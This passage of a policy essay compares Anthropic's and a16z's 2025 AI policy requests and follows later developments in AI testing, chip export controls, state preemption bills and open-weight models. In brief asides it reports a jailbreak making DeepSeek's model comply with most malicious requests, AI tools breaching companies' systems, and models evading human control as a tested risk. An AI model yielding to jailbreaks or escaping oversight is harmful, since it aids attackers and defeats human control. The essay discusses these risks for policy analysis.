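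Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, objected more to how little Anthropic requested. In *AI #107*, he called the requests a "least you can do" agenda that, export controls aside, imposed no costs on industry. He supported nearly all of them, but thought them far too small for a company that expected powerful AI within a few years. In a later post, *OpenAI #11*, he complained of "how aggressively" Anthropic had sidelined existential risk, but credited it with many thoughtful details. Mark Brakel, policy director of the Future of Life Institute, criticised the companies' lobbying as a whole. In an April 2025 talk, *The White House AI Action Plan*, he accused developers including Anthropic of stressing minor issues, presenting regulation as surrender to China and pushing for federal law to override the states. Anthropic's submission contains no request for federal law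 to override the states.

The defence is that officials had asked how to achieve dominance and would probably have ignored a submission about extinction. Even the Future of Life Institute adapted to its readers, putting its proposed moratorium under the heading of protecting "the presidency" from an out-of-control AI and asking for a council of religious leaders under the White House Faith Office. People with no interest in the wider safety agenda could also support AISI. Dean Ball, who later helped write the Action Plan, defended the institute that month because it had technical talent, no regulatory powers and, as far as he could tell, no progressive social agenda.

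This defence justifies the wording of Anthropic's submission better than its content. Anthropic could have used the language of national security to ask for a modest requirement, such as notifying the government before training a very large model, but Mowshowitz pointed out that it did not ask for even that.

### From AISI to CAISI

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed AISI the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. He complained of regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators, as Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recalled. But the centre survived, and the Action Plan gave it much of the job Anthropic had described. The plan recommended that CAISI work with other agencies to evaluate frontier systems for national-security risks, and that it also assess Chinese models.

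On the day the plan was released, Anthropic welcomed these provisions and the plan's support for research into how models work and how to control them. It now also asked for a national standard requiring leading developers to report publicly on their safety testing, which was close to what Mowshowitz had found missing in March, and wrote that the plan should have done more on this. It continued to oppose blocking state AI laws if the federal government did not act. By then the company had released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against weapons misuse, which it described as a precaution.

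CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The result supported Anthropic's earlier finding on R1, and CAISI, unlike Anthropic, does not compete with DeepSeek.

The administration's attitude changed in spring 2026 because of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that officials regarded it as a national-security risk. Platformer reported that they opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access from about 50 companies to 120. In May, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI test their models. The centre had already renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect Trump's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security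 testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

In August the White House finalized voluntary tests of AI models' hacking ability, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the official did not immediately explain what the government would measure or how it would report results. The White House then kept the framework from the public, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns* (CBS News, 2026).

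Other testing work is more public. In July 2026 NIST announced a platform that grades models on data their developers have not seen (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). It measures performance, which is closer to the service a16z wanted. In October the data company Scale published DualChem, a set of tests meant to help agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry. Scale made it in partnership with the centre, which FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) abbreviates as "CAISSI".

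Anthropic has therefore got most of the testing it asked for. Its condition for making tests compulsory appears nearly met, since the government judged Mythos a security risk. However, the White House chose to keep its tests voluntary.

### Chip controls after March 2025

The administration first moved towards Anthropic's position on chips and then away from it. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that H20 sales to China would need a licence, which in effect stopped them. In May the Commerce Department announced it was rescinding the Diffusion Rule and would not enforce it. That removed the 1,700-chip exemption, but also the caps and the framework for agreements between governments that Anthropic had wanted to build on. In July the administration reversed its H20 decision, and Nvidia said officials had assured it of licences.

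The Action Plan called denying advanced computing to adversaries a matter of national security. In its response, nine days after Nvidia's announcement, Anthropic argued that selling the H20 contradicted this. Trump went further in December 2025, saying Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the proceeds. In January 2026 the Commerce Department replaced its presumption against licences for such chips with case-by-case review. Sellers had to show, among other things, that the exports would not leave American buyers short. Platformer expected the alarm over Mythos to bring a new push for tighter controls, partly because David Sacks, who had argued for loosening them, had left his post as the president's AI adviser.

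### Do controls help China's chip makers?

Critics argue that the controls create a protected market for Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. Chinese companies that cannot buy from Nvidia have to buy from Huawei, which can spend the revenue on improving its chips, while programmers learn to write software for those chips. IFP supported the controls but conceded part of this argument, warning that broad bans could push supply chains away from American technology in the long term.

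Anthropic replied that American sales would not stop the Chinese government from pursuing self-reliance. It accepted that some Huawei chips calculate faster than the H20, but said that no Chinese chip matched the H20's memory speed and that Huawei struggled to make enough chips of any kind.

A ban on selling Nvidia chips to China gives Huawei customers if it lacks them. But if Huawei already sells every chip it can make, a ban adds little to its output in the short run and leaves Chinese developers with fewer chips overall. The evidence points mainly to a shortage of factory capacity. Huawei makes far fewer AI chips than Nvidia, and separate export controls keep the most advanced chip-making machines out of China. Anthropic could cite testimony about Huawei's production problems from Lutnick and another senior Commerce Department official, whose administration was about to allow H20 sales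 again.

The critics also have some evidence, since Chinese developers have been adapting their models to run on Huawei's Ascend chips and learning to manage without Nvidia. It is hard to say how much of this the controls caused. In the summer of 2025, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20 just after Washington had agreed to allow its sale again, which suggests that Anthropic was right about Beijing's intentions. The controls have probably sped up the switch to Huawei somewhat, but as long as Huawei's output stays limited, they are likely to deprive Chinese developers of more computing power than Huawei can replace.

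## Where the two sides disagree, and the evidence since

Much of what a16z and Anthropic asked for in March 2025 is compatible. For example, the government could give startups cheap computing power and also restrict chip sales to China. The two sides disagree over whether the law should govern how companies build AI models and whether states may write such rules. They also differ, though less than it first appears, over powerful models that anyone can download.

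### Development and use

a16z's slogan is "regulate use, do not regulate development". Matt Perault complained in an Andreessen Horowitz podcast that people hear only "do not regulate" and ignore the first half. The same model can write a fraudulent email or an honest advertisement, and the person sending it knows which. A rule on use reaches only the fraudster, while a rule on development raises costs for everybody. a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, which the firm published in December 2025, proposes more money, staff and technical expertise for the agencies that would bring these cases.

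The safety groups reply that punishment comes too late for a mass-casualty harm, and someone planning a biological attack may not fear it. Damages deter only those who could pay them, and a small company that caused a billion dollars of damage would go bankrupt first. If a model escaped its developer's control, there might be no human culprit. This argument supports rules for a narrow class of dangers, but not rules on ordinary AI products. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a June 2026 discussion draft, describes such a class. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from weapons assistance, autonomous crime or loss of control.

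On cyberattacks, a16z answers that AI creates no "net-new incremental risk", because it helps attackers and defenders alike. But equal help to both sides need not cancel out, since an attacker needs only one unpatched system and a defender has to fix them all. The argument is even weaker in biology, where a vaccine takes far longer to produce than an outbreak takes to spread.

Events in 2026 favoured the safety groups on this point. Officials objected to wider access to Anthropic's Mythos model because of what it could do, without waiting for a crime to prosecute, even though their administration shared most of a16z's views. This shows only that officials found after-the-fact punishment inadequate, not that any particular development rule would work. The most useful evidence would come from experiments that measure how much more a model helps a novice than a search engine does. a16z calls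 this difference "marginal risk" and wants policy to depend on it. Existing law probably suffices if the difference is small, but the case for acting before release is hard to reject if it is large.

### A ten-person company

a16z's other argument is that the cost of complying with development rules entrenches large firms. Perault's colleague Collin McCune contrasted five people in a garage with a thousand-person compliance team.

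A ten-person company could download an open-weight model, train it further on legal contracts and sell the result to law firms. Three sets of rules might apply to it: California's SB 53, in force since January 2026; New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027; and the June House draft. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares them and finds that the draft closely follows the state laws.

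| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | June 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing used in training | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Annual revenue before any duty applies | No minimum | No minimum | Over $50 million |
| Annual revenue before the heaviest duties apply | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
| Time to report a serious safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
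| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million per violation per day |

The company is far below the computing threshold. Training takes roughly six operations for each of a model's parameters and each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. If the model has 70 billion parameters and the company trains it on 100 million tokens of contracts, it uses about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than one two-millionth of the threshold. The company would have no obligations under any of the three.

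The definitions count fine-tuning together with the original training run, so if the downloaded model took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, a regulator might argue that the company that fine-tuned it had "trained" a frontier model. The June draft avoids this problem with its $50 million revenue floor. The state laws have no such floor, but they are most naturally read as covering only developers that used that much computing themselves. Even on the stricter reading, the company would have to publish a short report on its model and disclose serious incidents, but would not need the safety framework required of large developers.

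a16z's complaint is much stronger against laws like Colorado's, which put duties on developers according to what their product does. If the ten-person company sold a tool for screening job applicants, a law of that kind could reach it however little computing it used. The firm's general claim about startups therefore depends heavily on which law it has in mind.

When people tell Perault that a threshold means a rule "just applies to three or five companies", he answers that a16z wants many companies competing at the frontier, including some that do not exist yet. Sponsors of later House legislation made the argument he dislikes. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Representative Scott Franklin praised the bill for covering only a "handful of companies". Still, a startup that crosses the threshold can afford a lawyer,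 since a run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $140 million at $2 an hour for each H100 chip, with the chips running at 40% of their top speed.

The June draft could also hurt the ten-person company indirectly. Under the draft, releasing a model's weights can count as a "substantial modification", which would oblige the publisher to report on the model's risks. If that discouraged large developers from releasing models, the company would have fewer to build on. This is a better argument for a16z than the cost of compliance, but so far it is only a prediction.

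### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means that rules come to favour the companies they are supposed to govern. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the president's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing it by spreading fear. Anthropic already tests its models and publishes its safety policies, so a law requiring both costs it little and may cost its competitors more. The suspicion has some history. In 2023 a few leading companies negotiated voluntary safety commitments with the White House, and Perault pointed out that no one represented future startups. Some in the industry also proposed requiring developers to have a licence to build frontier models, which would have protected the companies that already had one.

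The example of the ten-person company is evidence against applying this charge to the state laws. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, but the law puts its heaviest duties on companies of Anthropic's size and none on a small firm adapting someone else's model, so it would be a poor way to suppress small competitors. Anthropic might still gain an advantage over large rivals that have done less safety work, but those rivals can afford to catch up.

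Critics accuse a16z of wanting to remove state rules and replace them with very little, which would benefit companies it partly owns. The example of the ten-person company supports their case. A ban on state regulation of model development would relieve OpenAI, in which a16z has invested, of real obligations, but it would do almost nothing for the ten-person company, because the frontier laws impose no obligations on it. a16z can answer that it is protecting small companies that could become the next OpenAI, and it may sincerely believe this, but its proposal would help the existing OpenAI first.

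Knowing what companies of different sizes spend on complying with SB 53, and whether new developers still reach the frontier despite it, would help us judge the two sides' rules. We can't judge those rules by either side's motives.

### Preemption from 2025 to 2026

Anthropic took no position on state law in its March 2025 submission. Within months it had to, because Republicans in Congress put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into that summer's budget bill. The moratorium covered laws that restricted AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, so it would have blocked many rules on use as well as development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed it and proposed a federal transparency law instead. Supporters offered to shorten the moratorium to five years, but in July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it.

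The Action Plan, published three weeks later, was softer. Officials recommended steering federal AI money away from states with burdensome rules, while respecting states' right to pass "prudent" ones. California enacted SB 53 in September. In December, Republican leaders tried and failed to add preemption to the annual defence bill, and Trump then signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also threatened some states' broadband funding, but it could not repeal state laws. *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center has contested every federal preemption move since.

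a16z published its nine-point roadmap the same month. Its division of work between Congress and the states had hardly changed since March, but the a16z roadmap went beyond the firm's March summary in several ways:

- It suggested that a federal office test what models can do in areas such as biological weapons, and whether they can evade human control. In March, Perault had described testing as a service to help startups improve their products.
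- It accepted that a federal law might require developers of the more powerful base models to publish basic facts, including who built a model, when, for what uses and under what licence.
- It proposed barring children under 13 from AI services without a parent's consent, with extra protections for older minors.
- It spelled out that states would keep their power over consumer protection, civil rights, children's safety and mental health, and that people could still sue for injuries.

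The first two changes brought a16z closer to Anthropic. A federal office that tests for loss of control goes further than what Anthropic explicitly requested in most of its submission. a16z still did not propose that developers publish safety assessments, report incidents or submit to audits.

In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a legislative framework that also asked it to override state rules on AI development. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June. It would bar states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, but let them keep their general laws and their rules on how people deploy and use AI. This is almost exactly the division of powers a16z proposed. In return, the draft offered the safety-focused side a requirement that large frontier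 developers publish a safety framework and pay for independent audits every six months, starting a year after enactment.

The June draft also shows how far apart the two camps are on transparency. The report it would require on each new frontier model begins with nearly the same facts as a16z's list, such as release date, languages and intended uses. It then adds the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of any outside testers and any other safety steps, none of which are on a16z's list.

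The bargain drew wide opposition. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) found opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups.

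The draft would have stopped states from regulating the development of any model while creating federal duties only for frontier developers. This was a flaw because it would have left no specific rules for developing smaller models. The draft's boundary between development and use was also hard to apply because, as the Future of Privacy Forum pointed out, a state chatbot law might require a company to change how it trains a model before release.

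### The FRONTIER Act and the elections

Obernolte and Trahan tried again in July with a narrower bill, which the Office of Rep. Obernolte described as part of the same wider framework. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) removes the minimum revenue for its lowest tier but raises the thresholds for heavier duties. A "large" developer needs more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, and a "very large" one needs more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending. Officials could raise these thresholds and the computing threshold, but not lower them. That protects future startups, but a dangerous model trained cheaply could fall outside the rules.

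This bill would stop states only from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers, which are transparency about catastrophic risk, audits and incident reports. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for 45 days on a preliminary finding and 90 on a final one. Disobeying a suspension could bring fines of up to $10 million a day. This power to suspend models is the most direct answer yet to the objection that punishment comes too late. It is also the furthest from what a16z wanted, because it covers every frontier developer regardless of revenue.

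Anthropic has argued that Congress must pass a rigorous federal law before preempting state laws. Both House proposals meet that condition in form, since they pair preemption with federal duties. The argument is now over what counts as rigorous, which is easier to negotiate than whether states should have any role.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. If the FRONTIER Act does not pass before then, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) argues that the elections will not end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard. Trump, who would have to sign one, wants preemption, and many Democrats want stronger duties, so a bargain like June's remains possible. Delay favours the states, because the RAISE Act takes effect in January and SB 315, which Illinois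 enacted in July, will require annual audits from 2028.

The patchwork of frontier laws probably does little harm in the meantime. The three states use the same computing threshold and ask for similar documents, and a company that reports incidents within 72 hours will also meet California's 15-day limit. The differences between states matter more for products such as chatbots and hiring tools, where startups are common. But the rules for these products mostly govern use, which a16z would leave to the states, so the ten-person company would still face much of the current patchwork under a16z's preferred settlement.

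### Open weights

In March 2025 a16z asked the government to support open-source AI, and Anthropic asked for export restrictions on "certain model weights". Whether these requests conflict depends on which weights Anthropic meant, which it did not specify. The Biden administration's diffusion rule had restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted models that their developers had published. According to *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026), officials judged that the benefits of open models "currently outweigh the risks". A restriction limited to closed models protects trade secrets and does not burden open developers. One that covered published weights would effectively ban open release, because a developer cannot put a file on the public internet and keep it inside the United States.

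Anthropic did not ask for such a ban, and it responded to DeepSeek's R1 by requesting government testing. But the two sides weigh the danger differently. Amodei had warned the Senate that people could repurpose open models for biological attacks. Ramaswamy and Perault want export law to keep its traditional exemption for open source, and they reject any liability for developers when others misuse their models. They cite a 2024 federal review that recommended monitoring open models without restricting them.

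In the Action Plan, officials sided with a16z on open models. They gave these models their own section, left release decisions to developers, and promised a supportive environment, including better access to computing for startups and academics. They also included provisions on testing frontier models, which gave Anthropic a way to find dangerous abilities, but they did not specify what should happen if testers found such abilities in a model about to become public.

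Chinese developers have meanwhile made American restrictions on open release less useful. Ramaswamy and Perault wrote in April 2026 that 80% of developers building with open-source tools use Chinese ones, that Chinese open models made up as much as 30% of AI usage in some weeks of 2025, and that Alibaba's Qwen models had passed 700 million downloads. These figures need some caution. The usage figure comes from a study by a16z and OpenRouter, a service for switching between models, whose customers are not typical of all AI users. The download figure doesn't measure the number of users, because one company may download the same model thousands of times. a16z also invests in OpenRouter and in open-source developers. The trend toward Chinese open models is nonetheless clear, and other observers have reported it too.

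In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees made a new kind of proposal. They called American companies' reliance on Chinese open models a security risk, as The Record reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, and recommended keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure and building up American alternatives. a16z has long asked for American alternatives. The restrictions are awkward for a firm that urges policymakers not to ban the use of open-source tools, particularly as its portfolio includes one of the companies the chairs named, the maker of the coding tool Cursor. They could also hurt the ten-person company more than any of the frontier laws, because if it had built its product on Qwen and wanted a federal customer, it would have to start again with another model.

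Federal testing, which both sides now support, is the most promising way to narrow the disagreement. If testers found that an open model gave little more help than models people can already download from China, restricting it would achieve almost nothing. If a model gave substantial new help with a biological weapon, a16z's position would be much harder to defend, because the firm has offered no way to stop its release.
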